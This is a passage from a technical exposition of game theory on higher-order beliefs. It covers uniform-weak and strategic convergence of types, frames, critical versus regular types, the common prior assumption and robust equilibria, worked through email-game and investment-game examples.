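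The 4M bound shows that behaviour follows the Prohorov distance here. To invest, a player needs to be sure enough that the state is good and that the other player will invest too. If 99% is sure enough for both players, it is sure enough at every order, and neither has to multiply the probabilities together.

In 2002, Stephen Morris found a special class of games in which convergence of repeated expectations does characterise continuity of behaviour. Chen and colleagues explain that his result relies on a weaker notion of a strict incentive, which lets the margins in a chain of justification become arbitrarily small. They require every margin to exceed some fixed positive amount, so small errors in belief cannot overturn the incentives.

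### Two descriptions of the same type

Mertens and Zamir's correspondence matches each hierarchy with a probability distribution over payoff states and other players' hierarchies. In the product topology, this correspondence is a *homeomorphism*, meaning it is continuous in both directions, so two hierarchies are close exactly when their distributions are. Economists use these distributions to calculate expected payoffs, so it matters whether the correspondence is also a homeomorphism in the uniform-weak topology.

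The 2010 paper claimed that changing the topology leaves the set of measurable events unchanged. It argued that each ball in the uniform-weak topology is a countable intersection of events about finite orders of belief. But without a countable dense set, an open set can require a union of uncountably many balls. The authors later found a counterexample and retracted the claim. The paper's theorems about behaviour do not depend on it, but the counterexample raised the question of whether a hierarchy determines a probability for each of the extra measurable events.

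Hellwig (2016), in *A Homeomorphism Theorem for the Universal Type Space*, proved that the correspondence is still a homeomorphism when players assign probabilities only to the original events and the uniform-weak distance measures how close two distributions are. His proof assumed that each distribution puts all its probability on a set with a countable dense subset. This assumption follows from the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Probability Measures on Product Spaces with Uniform Metrics* (Hellwig, 2017) later showed that the assumption always holds, so the theorem does not need the continuum hypothesis. It also showed that a hierarchy determines the probability of every extra event.

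Hellwig also warns that nearby labels or signals in a model do not guarantee nearby beliefs in the sense that matters for behaviour. In his version of the email game, the types are labelled 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and a further type, labelled 1, has common certainty of the risky state. Beliefs about the other player's label change continuously as the labels approach 1, but the hierarchies do not converge uniform-weakly, and the risky action is rationalizable only for the type labelled 1. Hellwig leaves open how to define closeness within such models so that it always agrees with the uniform-weak topology.

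### What a mechanism designer needs to know

A designer who has not yet chosen the game can use the 2017 equivalence to work out how accurately she has to describe the participants' beliefs. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and she can accept an error of 0.04 in the participants' incentives, a description within 0.01 of the truth at every order is good enough. If the errors at some orders do not shrink as she improves the description, its predictions will always be substantially wrong for some mechanisms.

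The designer can't check every order of belief by questioning bidders, but she can ask how their beliefs might have come to differ from her description. The error is small at every order if bidders occasionally mishear public information or give a small probability to facing very unusual rivals, but it may not be if they rely on long exchanges of private confirmations. This seems to be the most practical use of the result, although she needs to know something about where the bidders' information comes from.

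The equivalence also extends to infinite sets of states and actions if these sets are compact, payoffs are continuous, and a small change in the state has a similarly small effect on payoffs in all the games considered. Auctions with a continuum of bids usually fail the continuity condition, because a bidder who raises a losing bid very slightly may win. The original theorem covers auctions with a finite set of permitted bids and finitely many payoff states.

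Gizatulina and Hellwig have used the homeomorphism theorem to study how much of a participant's expected gain a designer can capture. As Hellwig reports, they prove that for all but a first-category collection of compact sets of types, entry fees can extract an arbitrarily large share of that gain. But the 4M bound grows in proportion to the largest possible payment, so if a fee schedule involves very large payments, the designer has to know the participants' beliefs correspondingly well to rely on the schedule.

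## Frames and the beliefs behind strategic convergence

Some types converge strategically without converging uniform-weakly, because the ordinary strategic topology lets the rate of convergence differ from game to game. Chen and colleagues (2017) identify a weaker condition on beliefs that is equivalent to strategic convergence. Like uniform-weak convergence, this condition applies to every order of belief at once, but it compares beliefs about fewer events.

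### Events that matter in a given game

In the investment game where investing yields 1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, investing is rationalizable exactly for types with common 2/3-belief of the good state. Suppose the modeller assumes common certainty of that state, but Ann, who is certain of the state herself, is also certain that Bob has common p-belief of it only up to p = 0.8. Her type is 0.2 away from the assumed one in the uniform-weak distance, yet both actions are still rationalizable for her. Bob matters to her here only through whether his beliefs allow him to invest. How she divides her probability among the types of Bob who can invest doesn't change which actions are rationalizable for her, but it can affect the uniform-weak distance, which counts disagreements about every event.

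Comparing beliefs about the single event "Bob can invest" would not be enough, because whether Bob can invest depends on his beliefs about whether Ann can. The relevant events have to form a self-contained system. Chen and colleagues call such a system a *frame*. It is a finite partition of each player's types into cells, with the following property:

Two types of Ann belong to the same cell of her partition if they assign the same probability to every combination of a payoff state and a cell of Bob's partition. The same holds with the roles reversed.

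For example, suppose we divide Ann's types by whether she thinks it at least 60% likely that Bob assigns probability 90% or more to the good state, and leave Bob's types undivided. This is not a frame, because two types of Ann can have the same beliefs about the state and still belong to different cells. It becomes a frame if we also divide Bob's types by whether he assigns probability 90% or more to the good state. Ann's beliefs about Bob's cells then determine her cell, and Bob's beliefs about the state determine his.

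Any finite partition based only on first-order beliefs is a frame, because a player's beliefs about the state and the other player's cells include her beliefs about the state. Adding layers, as in the example, produces frames for any finite order. Chen and colleagues show that the cells can be as small as we like at any chosen order, so types that converge on every frame also converge in the product topology.

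Common p-belief gives a frame that depends on all orders of belief. The frame divides each player's types by whether they have common p-belief of the good state. Ann has this common p-belief exactly when she assigns probability at least p to the event that the state is good and Bob has it too. Her belief about the state and Bob's cell therefore determines her own cell.

Rationalizable actions in a given game also define a frame, in which two types are in the same cell if they have the same rationalizable actions. Suppose that two types of Ann agree on the probability of each state together with each possible set of rationalizable actions for Bob. Then both types can hold the same conjectures about the state and Bob's action, so they can justify the same actions. Chen and colleagues call this frame the *strategic frame* of the game. In the investment game, it is the common p-belief frame with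 p = 2/3.

Some frames do not come from any game. In a strategic frame, the types with a smallest possible set of rationalizable actions form an open set in the product topology, by upper hemicontinuity. But dividing types by whether the probability they assign to the good state is rational gives two sets, neither of which is open. Chen and colleagues nevertheless state their theorem for all frames, because we can check whether something is a frame from beliefs alone, whereas finding a strategic frame requires solving a game.

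### The characterisation

The distance on a frame has the same recursive definition as the uniform-weak distance, but at each order it uses only events that combine payoff states with cells of the other player's partition. A type t′ is within δ of t if it assigns each enlarged event at least the probability that t assigns the original event, minus δ. Types converge uniform-weakly on the frame if the largest of these distances across all orders goes to zero. The distance is not symmetric, so t′ can be close to t when t is far from t′.

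The main theorem is that types converge strategically if and only if they converge uniform-weakly on every frame. The rate may differ from frame to frame, just as the rate of strategic convergence may differ from game to game. Uniform-weak convergence is equivalent to convergence on all frames at a single rate.

Convergence on every frame is sufficient for strategic convergence because it includes convergence on each game's strategic frame. In a game with payoffs between −M and M, if t′ is less than δ away from t on this frame, every action that is rationalizable for t is 4Mδ-rationalizable for t′. This is the same bound as for the uniform-weak distance, and the proof is similar. It only requires ranking combinations of a payoff state and a set of actions that Bob can justify, which are exactly the combinations that the strategic frame describes.

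Conversely, Chen and colleagues show that if types fail to converge on some frame, their behaviour fails to converge in some game. In the game they build, each player reports a probability distribution over the payoff state and the other player's cell, choosing from a finite grid. Because the partition is a frame, Ann's report about Bob also identifies a cell of her own. Bob's score can therefore depend on how well he predicts the state and that cell.

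The rest of the argument is much the same as for the game that tests closeness to a finite type. Each round of elimination tests one more order of belief. Since a frame has finitely many cells, one finite game with one fixed margin is enough for all orders. A discrepancy at order 1,000 can therefore affect behaviour as much as one at order 2, provided it concerns the events in the frame.

### Players overwhelmed by evidence

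A variation on the email exchange shows how much weaker this condition can be. The modeller assumes Rubinstein's endless exchange, but once the number on a real player's screen reaches some n, that player concludes from the evidence that the risky state is common certainty. Players with lower numbers have the same beliefs as in the model, except that they expect the other player to reach this conclusion if that player's number is high enough.

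Suppose the two states are equally likely and the network loses half of all messages. In the modeller's version, Ann₁₀ assigns probability 2/3 to facing Bob₉ and 1/3 to facing Bob₁₀. If the threshold is 10, the real Ann₁₀ is certain that she faces Bob₁₀ and that he is also overwhelmed. These beliefs have no common prior, because Bob₉ thinks he may be facing Ann₁₀, while she is certain she is not facing him.

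The real players' types are always at least 1/3 away from the assumed ones in the uniform-weak distance, because the real types belong to a finite model and every finite type is at least that far from every type in this email exchange. Raising the threshold only moves the discrepancy to a higher order. With a threshold of 10, Ann₁'s beliefs match the assumed ones for the first 37 orders and differ at the 38th.

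Yet for any number on the screen, the real type converges strategically to the assumed type as the threshold rises. Upper hemicontinuity explains this fairly directly. Because a finite game has finitely many actions, each such game has a number N such that any action rationalizable for an email type beyond N is also rationalizable for email types arbitrarily far along the chain. Those types converge to common certainty in the product topology, so the action must be rationalizable under common certainty too. If the threshold is above N, an overwhelmed player can therefore justify every action that the modeller's player with the same number can justify.

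Players with lower numbers can then keep their original conjectures, because the overwhelmed players they may face still have all the actions those conjectures require. So every action that the model allows for Ann₃, for example, remains rationalizable for her. Any action that the model excludes for her is also excluded once the threshold is high enough, because her beliefs converge at each order. Chen and colleagues prove the result by applying similar reasoning to the cells of an arbitrary frame, and find that the distance on that frame is exactly zero once the threshold is high enough for it.

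In the investment game, an overwhelmed player can justify investing, but no player in the modeller's exchange can. The overwhelmed type is nonetheless close to the email type on the game's frame, because the distance is asymmetric and the overwhelmed type can justify every action the email type can. The model still gives the right prediction for everyone below the threshold.

The required threshold depends on the game. For any threshold, some game with enough actions will reveal a substantial difference in behaviour, so this result would not reassure a designer who has yet to choose the game. For a modeller with a particular game in mind, it means that predictions from the endless exchange can hold for players who do not believe that the exchange supports endless doubts. Although the story is about bounded rationality, its players still carry out every round of elimination, and only their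 beliefs are unusual.

### Convergence in common beliefs

Frames are abstract, and it would be easier to check a condition stated in terms of common p-belief, which already characterises closeness to common certainty of a state. Chen and colleagues therefore define *convergence in common beliefs*. Types t¹, t², … converge to t in this sense if, for every order k and every δ > 0, the following is true for all large n, whatever the event E and the probability p:

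If t has common p-belief of E, then tⁿ has common (p − δ)-belief that the state and the players' k-order beliefs are within δ of those in E.

The event E can concern the players' beliefs as well as the state, and p can differ between players. If Bob's required probability is zero, the condition concerns only Ann's beliefs. On its own, this case is equivalent to convergence in the product topology.

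Strategic convergence implies convergence in common beliefs, because frames built from common p-belief reveal any failure of common beliefs to converge. The converse is false. The paper's counterexample is a cycle of beliefs, shown here with specific numbers. Ann has types W and Y, and Bob has types X and Z. All four types are certain that the state is good.

| Type | Type it expects to face | Probability | Matching action | Succeeds if the state is good and the other plays | Cost of the action |
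|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (Ann) | X | 0.8 | w | x | 0.8 |
| X (Bob) | Y | 0.6 | x | y | 0.6 |
| Y (Ann) | Z | 0.6 | y | z | 0.6 |
| Z (Bob) | W | 0.6 | z | w | 0.6 |

The remaining probability goes to opponents who are certain that the state is bad and whose other beliefs are chosen to add no common beliefs. The last three columns describe a simple game that illustrates the problem. An action's payoff is 1 minus its cost if it succeeds and minus its cost if it fails. Staying out has a payoff of 0. If each type plays its matching action, each type's expected payoff is exactly 0, so each of the four actions is rationalizable for its type.

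The sequence of types W¹, W², … converges to W in the product topology. W¹ is certain that the state is bad. For each n, Zⁿ is like Z but expects Wⁿ in place of W, Yⁿ expects Zⁿ, and Xⁿ expects Yⁿ. Wⁿ⁺¹ is certain that the state is good and assigns probability 0.7 to X, 0.1 to Xⁿ and 0.2 to an opponent who is certain that the state is bad.

W¹ cannot justify w, so Z¹ cannot justify z, Y¹ cannot justify y and X¹ cannot justify x. W² then gives w at most a 0.7 probability of success, below the 0.8 it needs to break even. The same reasoning applies on every trip around the cycle. However large n is, w survives only if players tolerate a loss of 0.1, so the types do not converge strategically.

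Common p-belief does not capture the difference because it sets one required probability for each player and applies it at every step. Ann appears in the cycle as both W and Y, and Y assigns only 0.6 to facing Z, so W's extra confidence adds nothing to what Ann and Bob commonly believe. Wⁿ⁺¹ still assigns 0.7 to X, which is more than common 0.6-belief requires. A frame does capture the difference because it can require 0.8 of Ann at one point in the cycle and 0.6 at another.

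This result was somewhat surprising because earlier work had found that common beliefs characterise strategic convergence when players have a common prior and the modeller judges the whole model ex ante. Bergemann and colleagues remark that the connection between frames and approximate common knowledge had been unclear. They show that two models with a common prior are close in their ex ante sense exactly when, with high probability under each model, the players' hierarchies are close in the strategic topology to hierarchies from the other. A modeller who uses the strategic topology need not require approximate common knowledge separately, because closeness on frames already implies it.

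### What changes when the model is finite

If t is a finite type, the distinctions disappear. Chen and colleagues prove that the following five conditions are then equivalent, even if the types approaching t are infinite:

- The types converge to t uniform-weakly.
- They converge uniform-strategically.
- They converge strategically.
- They converge uniform-weakly on every frame.
- They converge in common beliefs.

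This is because in a finite model, some finite order of belief is enough to tell all the types apart. In the misheard announcement with an error rate of 10%, first-order beliefs are enough. Suppose that a real player's second-order beliefs are within 0.03 of those of the type who heard "good". Suppose also that she has common 0.99-belief that both players' second-order beliefs are within 0.03 of those of some type in the model. The proof then implies that her beliefs at every order are within 0.04 of those of the type who heard "good".

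For a finite model, the modeller can therefore check whether the players' beliefs are close to the model's up to some finite order, and whether it is nearly common certainty that they are, instead of comparing beliefs order by order without end. This seems the most usable form of the result, since most applied models are finite, although the second check still concerns every order of belief.

### What passing or failing the test means

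If a change in beliefs passes the frame test, the model's predictions are robust to it in every finite game. If the change fails, the predictions are not robust to it in at least one game, which may not be the one the modeller is studying. Chen and colleagues say that failure "raises a flag" and that the modeller must then examine the game at hand. No test that ignores payoffs can raise fewer false alarms than the frame test and still guarantee robustness in every game.

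When the game is known, convergence on its strategic frame alone is enough for its predictions to be robust, but it is not necessary. Suppose each player can buy a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if the state is good, and neither player's payoff depends on what the other does. Ann's behaviour is robust as long as her first-order beliefs converge. Her type may still fail to converge on the game's frame, because that also requires her beliefs about whether Bob would buy to converge.

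Chen and colleagues compare their criterion with David Blackwell's ordering of statistical experiments from the early 1950s. Experiment B is a *garbling* of experiment A if adding noise to A's results would reproduce B's. In that case, every decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B. Otherwise, some decision-maker does better with B, although perhaps not the one we care about. Economists still find the ordering useful because it is exact and easy to check. Chen and colleagues' criterion is also exact, but it is harder to check because it involves infinitely many frames, whereas checking for a garbling between two finite experiments takes a finite calculation. The criterion can be checked in the email example because one argument covers every frame.

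Later economists supplemented Blackwell's theorem with results for narrower classes of decisions, and a similar approach would be valuable here. A modeller may not know the exact payoffs but may know, for instance, that players want to match each other's actions. Chen and colleagues use a problem with one person to show how awkward such results can be. An agent chooses high or low, and the modeller knows only that high is better when θ is at or above some cutoff and low is better when it is below. There are two cases:

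- If the agent is certain which side of the cutoff θ is on, her choice is robust exactly when the perturbed beliefs become nearly certain of the same side. How they divide the probability within that side is irrelevant.
- If she is uncertain, the perturbed probability of every single value of θ has to converge.

For example, let θ be −1, 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0. Suppose choosing high instead of low gains 2 when θ is 1, gains 1 when θ is 0, and loses 2 when θ is −1. Two agents can both assign probability 1/2 to θ being at least 0 and still have different incentives. An agent who thinks 1 and −1 equally likely is indifferent, while one who thinks 0 and −1 equally likely expects to lose 0.5 by choosing high. Even for this simple class, whether the test uses coarse or fine events depends on the original belief. The paper leaves open which properties of games would lead to manageable conditions.

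Rank beliefs provide such a condition for coordination games like those in the global-games literature. Since 2017, the clearest progress has been on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) compares models by how much they change the *value* of these games, the expected payoff that optimal play secures. Near a model with countably many types, values converge exactly when the distribution of the players' finite-order beliefs converges, so very high orders matter less and less. For zero-sum games, an email exchange that rarely loses messages is therefore close to common certainty of the state. The 2019 version, *Value-based distance between the information structures*, uses the email game to show that convergence in either strategic topology is strictly more demanding than convergence in value.

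This makes sense because opponents in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by coordinating. But the result is about ex ante payoffs, not the actions of a particular type. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, many different outcomes of a zero-sum game can have the same value.

*Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) addresses the related question of which equilibria survive small changes to the model. It covers games in which players want to choose higher actions when others do and a single function, called a potential, summarises everyone's incentives. It shows that the robust set of equilibria in these games includes one in which players need no device to correlate their actions. The result does not identify which changes in beliefs are harmless for all rationalizable actions.

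For a single fixed game, Gossner and Veiel prove that their round-by-round description of types is the unique smallest one that suffices to compute every round of elimination. Each description is justified by a belief about the payoff state and the other player's description, so the descriptions are self-contained, much as a frame is. A modeller who knows only what kind of game it is still has no comparable general method.

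## Critical types and the fragility of common models

Frames let a modeller check a particular change in beliefs, but he may not know which changes matter. Ely and Pęski (2011), in *Critical Types*, ask which types are robust to every change that affects only very high orders of belief. They call a type *critical* if its rationalizable behaviour in some game is sensitive to assumptions about arbitrarily high-order beliefs, and *regular* otherwise. More precisely, a type t is critical if some sequence of types converges to t in the product topology but not in the strategic topology, which compares types by their behaviour in all finite games.

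It is easy to confuse this with two other claims about fragility.

| Claim | What is given | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| The type is critical | A type | A game and a sequence of nearby types whose behaviour in it differs |
| The prediction in this game is fragile | A type and a game | A sequence of nearby types whose behaviour differs |
| This change in beliefs is harmful | A type and a sequence | A game in which behaviour differs |

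Common certainty of the good state is critical, because the email types approach it but cannot justify investing when a failed investment loses 2 and a successful one gains 1. But if each player only decides whether to buy a ticket that pays in the good state, changes to high-order beliefs don't affect the prediction. If the change consists of rare mishearing, predictions survive in every game. The structure theorem applies to a given game, whereas the results on frames are about a given sequence of types.

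### Common belief in a non-trivial event

Ely and Pęski prove that a type is critical if and only if, for some p above 0, however small, it has common p-belief in a closed event that excludes some types. An event here sets a condition on Ann's type and a condition on Bob's, such as "each assigns at least 0.3 to the good state". It is closed if, whenever a type violates its condition, finitely many of that type's orders of belief, known up to some small error, are enough to show that it does.

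In 2017, Chen and colleagues restated the theorem without the restriction to separate conditions, allowing any closed event about the state and both types together. This is too broad. For example, one such event excludes only the case in which the state is bad but both players assign probability above 0.95 to its being good. A player who is that confident thinks this case less than 5% likely, and a less confident player knows that it has not occurred. Every type therefore has common 0.95-belief in the event, so every type would be critical.

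The earlier example of the misheard announcement, with an error rate of 10%, shows why a shared belief makes a type critical. Both players are certain that each of them assigns the good state a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Predictions in the following game depend on that belief. Each player can bet on the good state, bet on the bad state, or stay out and get 0. A bet wins 1 if it is right and the other player also bets, on either state. Otherwise it loses 2.

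If Ann heard "good" and expects Bob to bet, she expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from betting on the good state. A player who heard "bad" expects the same from the opposite bet. Betting is therefore strictly rationalizable for both types, by a margin of 0.7. Now change the beliefs as follows:

1. Let u be a player who thinks the two states equally likely. Either bet gives u at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so u stays out.
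2. Let g₁ and b₁ have the same beliefs about the state as the players who heard "good" and "bad", but be certain that the other player is of type u. They expect −2 from any bet, so they stay out too.
3. Let g₂ and b₂ have the beliefs of the original types, with g₁ and b₁ in place of the original opponents. They also expect −2 and stay out. Continue in the same way.

The type gₙ agrees with the original at the first n orders of belief, but it can never bet. This chain requires only a player, far down the hierarchy, who is less sure of the state than the model allows. Unlike the structure theorem, it doesn't require a state in which some action is dominant.

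The same construction works for any closed event E that excludes some type u. For each n, we can change t's beliefs beyond order n so that the chain ends with a player who is certain of facing u. That player gives no probability to facing a type in E, so she has no common p-belief in E for any positive p. The same is then true of a player who is certain of facing her, and so on back up the chain. The changed types converge to t in the product topology, but t has a common belief in E and none of them does. Since strategic convergence would preserve common beliefs, their behaviour must differ from t's in some game.

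For the converse, suppose that in a game with payoffs between −M and M, an action is strictly rationalizable for Ann's type by a margin η, but is not rationalizable for some types arbitrarily close to hers. Call a type like Ann's fragile, and suppose she assigns a probability below η/(4M) to Bob's being fragile. If Bob is not fragile, the actions that Ann's conjecture attributes to him are also rationalizable for all types near his. A type close to Ann's can then keep almost the same conjecture about Bob when he is not fragile. Changes to her conjecture when he is fragile can shift the payoff difference between her action and any other by less than η. Her action would therefore remain rationalizable, which contradicts the assumption that Ann's type is fragile.

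So every fragile type assigns probability at least η/(4M) to the other player being fragile, and therefore has common p-belief in fragility with p = η/(4M). The set of fragile types is closed by upper hemicontinuity. It does not contain every type, because each fragile type lies on a boundary between types that can justify some action and types that cannot. A player who has no common p-belief, for any p > 0, in a closed set that excludes some types is therefore not fragile, and her reasons for acting do not depend on an infinite chain of other people's reasons.

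### Which models contain critical types

The theorem makes it easy to classify the models in the preceding sections.

In the simplest case, common certainty of a state, the event is that both players assign probability 1 to the state, and p is 1. Even common 0.01-belief of a state would make a type critical.

In a finite model, the players have common certainty that their types are on a finite list. A finite list is a closed set that omits almost all of the universal type space, so every finite type is critical. Even a detail that looks harmless, such as a commonly known error rate, can make a type critical.

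The endless email exchange has infinitely many types, but adding the type with common certainty of the risky state makes the set closed, so these types are critical too. Ann₃, whose screen shows 3, illustrates that a critical type's predictions need not be fragile in every game. If taking the risky action alone loses 4 and success gains 2, the safe action is her only rationalizable one, and it remains so for every type close enough to hers. If the loss is instead 1 and messages fail 10% of the time, the risky action is strictly rationalizable for her, but it is not rationalizable for nearby types whose chain of beliefs ends with someone certain that the state is safe.

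Chen and colleagues (2010) report that under a common prior, almost all types are critical. If the prior rules out some region of the universal type space, the players have common certainty that their types lie outside it. A prior that rules out nothing still produces common p-belief when p is low. Suppose that a closed event E has prior probability 0.99. We remove the types that assign less than 1/4 to the other player's being in E, then those that assign less than 1/4 to the other player's having survived, and so on. Each removed type places more than three quarters of its probability on opponents who are already excluded, so the removals add little probability, and common 1/4-belief in E fails with probability at most 0.015. By choosing events with prior probabilities approaching 1, we can cover all types except a set of probability zero.

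In *The e-mail game phenomenon*, Chen and Xiong (2013) show that this fragility appears even in simple games. They define a notion of strategic discontinuity that generalises Rubinstein's example, and show that almost all types in finite or common-prior models display it in such games.

This result is so broad that it limits the usefulness of the classification. If nearly every model that economists use is critical, a modeller cannot use the label to decide which of two models to trust.

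### What a regular type looks like

A regular player can have no common belief with her opponent, however weak, in any closed event that excludes something. Disorderly beliefs are not enough to make a player regular. The type that Chen and Xiong built in 2008 from a never-repeating sequence of states is still critical, because both players have common certainty of a closed event, namely that everyone is certain of some state. The type would be critical even if every finite pattern appeared somewhere in the sequence.

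We can build a regular type in stages. We first list the conditions that finitely many orders of belief can establish, such as "Bob assigns between 0.41 and 0.42 to the good state". A countable list is enough to cover every open region of the universal type space. We then start with any type and change its beliefs beyond some order so that Ann is certain that Bob is certain, and so on, with the chain ending in certainty that a player meets the first condition. Next, we keep the orders used so far fixed and change the higher orders so that a longer chain ends in certainty that a player meets the second condition. We continue in this way through the list.

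Each order of belief stops changing after finitely many stages, so the process defines a complete hierarchy. If a closed event excludes some types, it excludes every type that meets a particular condition on the list. At the depth corresponding to that condition, Ann's chain of certainty ends with a player outside the event. No such event is therefore common p-belief for any positive p, so the resulting type is regular.

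Ely and Pęski describe regular types as "perhaps inconvenient to use in applications". The investment game suggests a more serious problem. If success pays 99 and failure costs 1, investing is rationalizable exactly for types with common 0.01-belief of the good state, and no regular type has that. A player with a regular type could be certain of the good state, certain that Bob is certain of it, and so on for fifty orders, and still have to stay out. Regular types therefore rule out this kind of coordination altogether, even though they may look free of assumptions.

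### Rare in one topology, typical in another

Regular types are nevertheless generic in the product topology. Ely and Pęski show that they form a *residual* set, so the critical types are of first category, like the fractions on the number line. This follows from the argument about fragile types. For any one game and margin, the fragile types lie within boundaries that contain no open set, and countably many games and margins are enough to reveal every critical type, so countably many such boundaries cover the critical types. Critical types are still dense, because finite types are critical and dense.

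Chen and colleagues showed in 2017 that this is reversed in the strategic topology, where the critical types form an open and dense set. Density follows from the 2006 theorem that finite types come arbitrarily close to every type's behaviour. For openness, a critical type has common p-belief in a closed event that excludes something. Types that behave similarly have common belief, at a slightly lower level, in a slightly larger event. If the enlargement is small enough, this event still excludes something, so these types are critical too.

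Using a regular type as a model does not fully protect a modeller against mistakes about high-order beliefs, even though regular types' behaviour changes continuously. Suppose he knows the first fifty orders of a player's beliefs, and all of them match common certainty of the good state. He can model her as a regular type with the same fifty orders, and his predictions will be robust to changes beyond some sufficiently high order. But if she really has common certainty of the good state, both investing and staying out are rationalizable for her, while only staying out is rationalizable for the regular type, so that order must be higher than fifty. Knowing a hundred or a thousand orders would not help, because any finite number of them is consistent with both critical and regular types.

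Continuity at the assumed type protects a modeller only if the true type is close enough to it, and he cannot verify here that it is. It seems better to ask what the players plausibly have in common, even approximately, and to build that into the model.

No type is safe under the uniform standard, which requires one rate of convergence across all games. For any type t, we can change the beliefs beyond order n in two ways, so that one chain of beliefs ends in certainty of the good state and the other in certainty of the bad state. The two resulting types are distance 1 apart in the uniform-weak topology, so at least one of them is at least 1/2 away from t. This holds for every n, even though both types converge to t order by order as n grows. Because uniform-weak convergence is equivalent to uniform strategic convergence, every type is "uniformly critical", as Chen and colleagues observe.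 A mechanism designer who has not yet chosen her game therefore cannot avoid this fragility by choosing a different type.

These results concern games in which players move simultaneously. The working paper *Critical Types in Dynamic Games* extends the definition of critical types to games with several stages and reports that some of Ely and Pęski's conclusions fail in those games.

### Common priors

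The common prior assumption leads to a similar reversal. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) shows that if the players' priors in a finite model give positive probability to the same states, a common-prior model can reproduce their beliefs up to any finite order. Common-prior types are therefore dense in the product topology, and the common-prior version of the structure theorem relies on this result. *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models* (Lipman 2010) shows that in countably infinite models a common prior also restricts the tails of the players' beliefs.

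Lipman's result is surprising, because Aumann's theorem says that people with a common prior cannot have common certainty that they disagree. Suppose it is common certainty that Ann assigns 0.9 to state L and Bob assigns 0.9 to state R. A chain of types with a common prior can imitate this:

- The types are Ann₁, Bob₁, Ann₂, Bob₂ and so on, and each can meet only its neighbours in the chain.
- The state is L when Ann₁ meets Bob₁, R when Bob₁ meets Ann₂, L when Ann₂ meets Bob₂, and so on, alternating.
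- Each meeting is nine times as likely as the one before it.

Except at the two ends, every Ann assigns 0.9 to L and every Bob assigns 0.9 to R, because each thinks the later of the two possible meetings is nine times as likely. The chain must end because the probabilities must add up to 1. If it ends with an Ann, she is certain that the state is R. A type n steps from the nearer end matches the disagreement in its first n orders of belief.

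The common prior makes such types very unlikely. In a long chain, the type ten steps before the final Ann has a prior probability of about one in 390 million. It matters more for behaviour that each type assigns 90% probability to facing the next type towards the final Ann.

Suppose the players are offered the trade from the discussion of the strategic topology. If both accept, Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 2 in state L, and the payoffs are reversed in state R. A player who accepts alone loses 2. With common certainty of the disagreement, accepting is strictly rationalizable for both, since each expects up to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In the chain, the final type of Ann refuses because she is certain of R. The type of Bob before her can gain only if she accepts, so he refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier type in turn. The common-prior types therefore never trade, however many orders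 of their beliefs match those under common certainty of the disagreement.

Lipman warned against reading his result as a foundation for the common prior assumption, because behaviour can differ in this way. In 2017, Chen and colleagues showed that the problem is generic. They call a type a *common-prior type* if some common prior gives it positive probability, and prove that the set of all other types contains an open and dense set in the strategic topology.

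A small change is enough to make any type inconsistent with a common prior. Suppose we change one of Ann's types so that she assigns probability one in a million to an opponent who has common certainty of the disagreement about L and R. If a common prior gave Ann's new type positive probability, it would also give that opponent's type positive probability, which Aumann's theorem rules out.

But the new type is also within one millionth of the original at every order of belief. If the original was a common-prior type, the original's model still gives nearly the right predictions for the new type in any game with moderate payoffs. So genericity shows that common-prior models cannot approximate every type's behaviour as accurately as we like, but it does not show that the error is usually large. The error is large for the players who openly disagree about the trade. As Chen and colleagues conclude,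 we have to judge case by case whether a common prior is a good approximation.

The definition also excludes many standard models. In a global game with normally distributed signals, each signal has probability zero, so none of the game's types counts as a common-prior type, even though the model has a common prior. Such a prior has no *atoms*, meaning single types with positive probability. But if the definition dropped the requirement of positive probability, every type would qualify.

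Chen and colleagues therefore also compare whole models from an ex ante perspective. Two models are close if every type in each has a close counterpart in the other. A model counts as a common-prior model if its types are exactly the *support* of the prior, the smallest closed set to which the prior gives probability 1. This definition covers priors without atoms. The set of models without a common prior again contains an open and dense set, this time in both the strategic and the product topology.

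The chain of types shows how this can be true even order by order, despite Lipman's result. A type in the middle of the chain closely resembles a player in the model of open disagreement. The last Ann in the chain does not, because she is certain of R, while every Ann in that model assigns 0.9 to L. A longer chain puts her further from the middle, but every common-prior model built this way contains a type like her.

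## Robust equilibria and changes to the whole information structure

An economist who studies hundreds of auctions may not mind that a type with awkward beliefs exists, as long as that type is rare. To find out how rare it is, she has to look at the whole *information structure*, which is the joint distribution of the payoff state and all the players' types before anyone learns anything. Most work that takes this ex ante view assumes a common prior, so that each type has a single probability.

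Even if the payoffs are almost certainly the ones a modeller assumed, the players may not behave as the model predicts. The investment game with θ = 0.4 shows why. Investing pays 0.4 if the other player invests too and −0.6 otherwise, so a player stays out if she thinks it more than 40% likely that the other will stay out.

This example reuses the random whole number n from the discussion of common p-belief, where n equals k with probability δ(1 − δ)ᵏ. Ann again learns which of {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and Bob learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains it. When n is 0, Ann now has a private reason never to invest. In every other case, both players have the usual payoffs.

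With δ = 0.001, Ann has unusual payoffs only one time in a thousand, and n is typically in the hundreds. But a player who learns a pair thinks the lower number slightly more likely, so the same argument works upwards from 0, and staying out is the only rationalizable action for every type. The low prior probability of unusual payoffs does not limit how many other types base their choice, through a chain of beliefs, on the possibility that Ann has them.

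### Equilibria that survive every unlikely perturbation

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive all perturbations of this kind. They begin with a game of complete information, in which the payoffs are common certainty. An *ε-elaboration* of this game has the same players and actions and a common prior. With probability 1 − ε, every player has the original payoffs and knows it. The definition does not restrict the payoffs in the remaining cases, the number of types, or how closely the players' signals are related.

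An equilibrium is *robust* if, for every δ > 0, every ε-elaboration with small enough ε has an equilibrium in which the overall probability of each combination of actions is within δ of its probability in the original equilibrium. In the lecture slides *Robustness to Incomplete Information*, Oyama (2023) describes this definition as suited to an analyst who knows that his model is a good approximation but does not know how the players' remaining uncertainty is structured.

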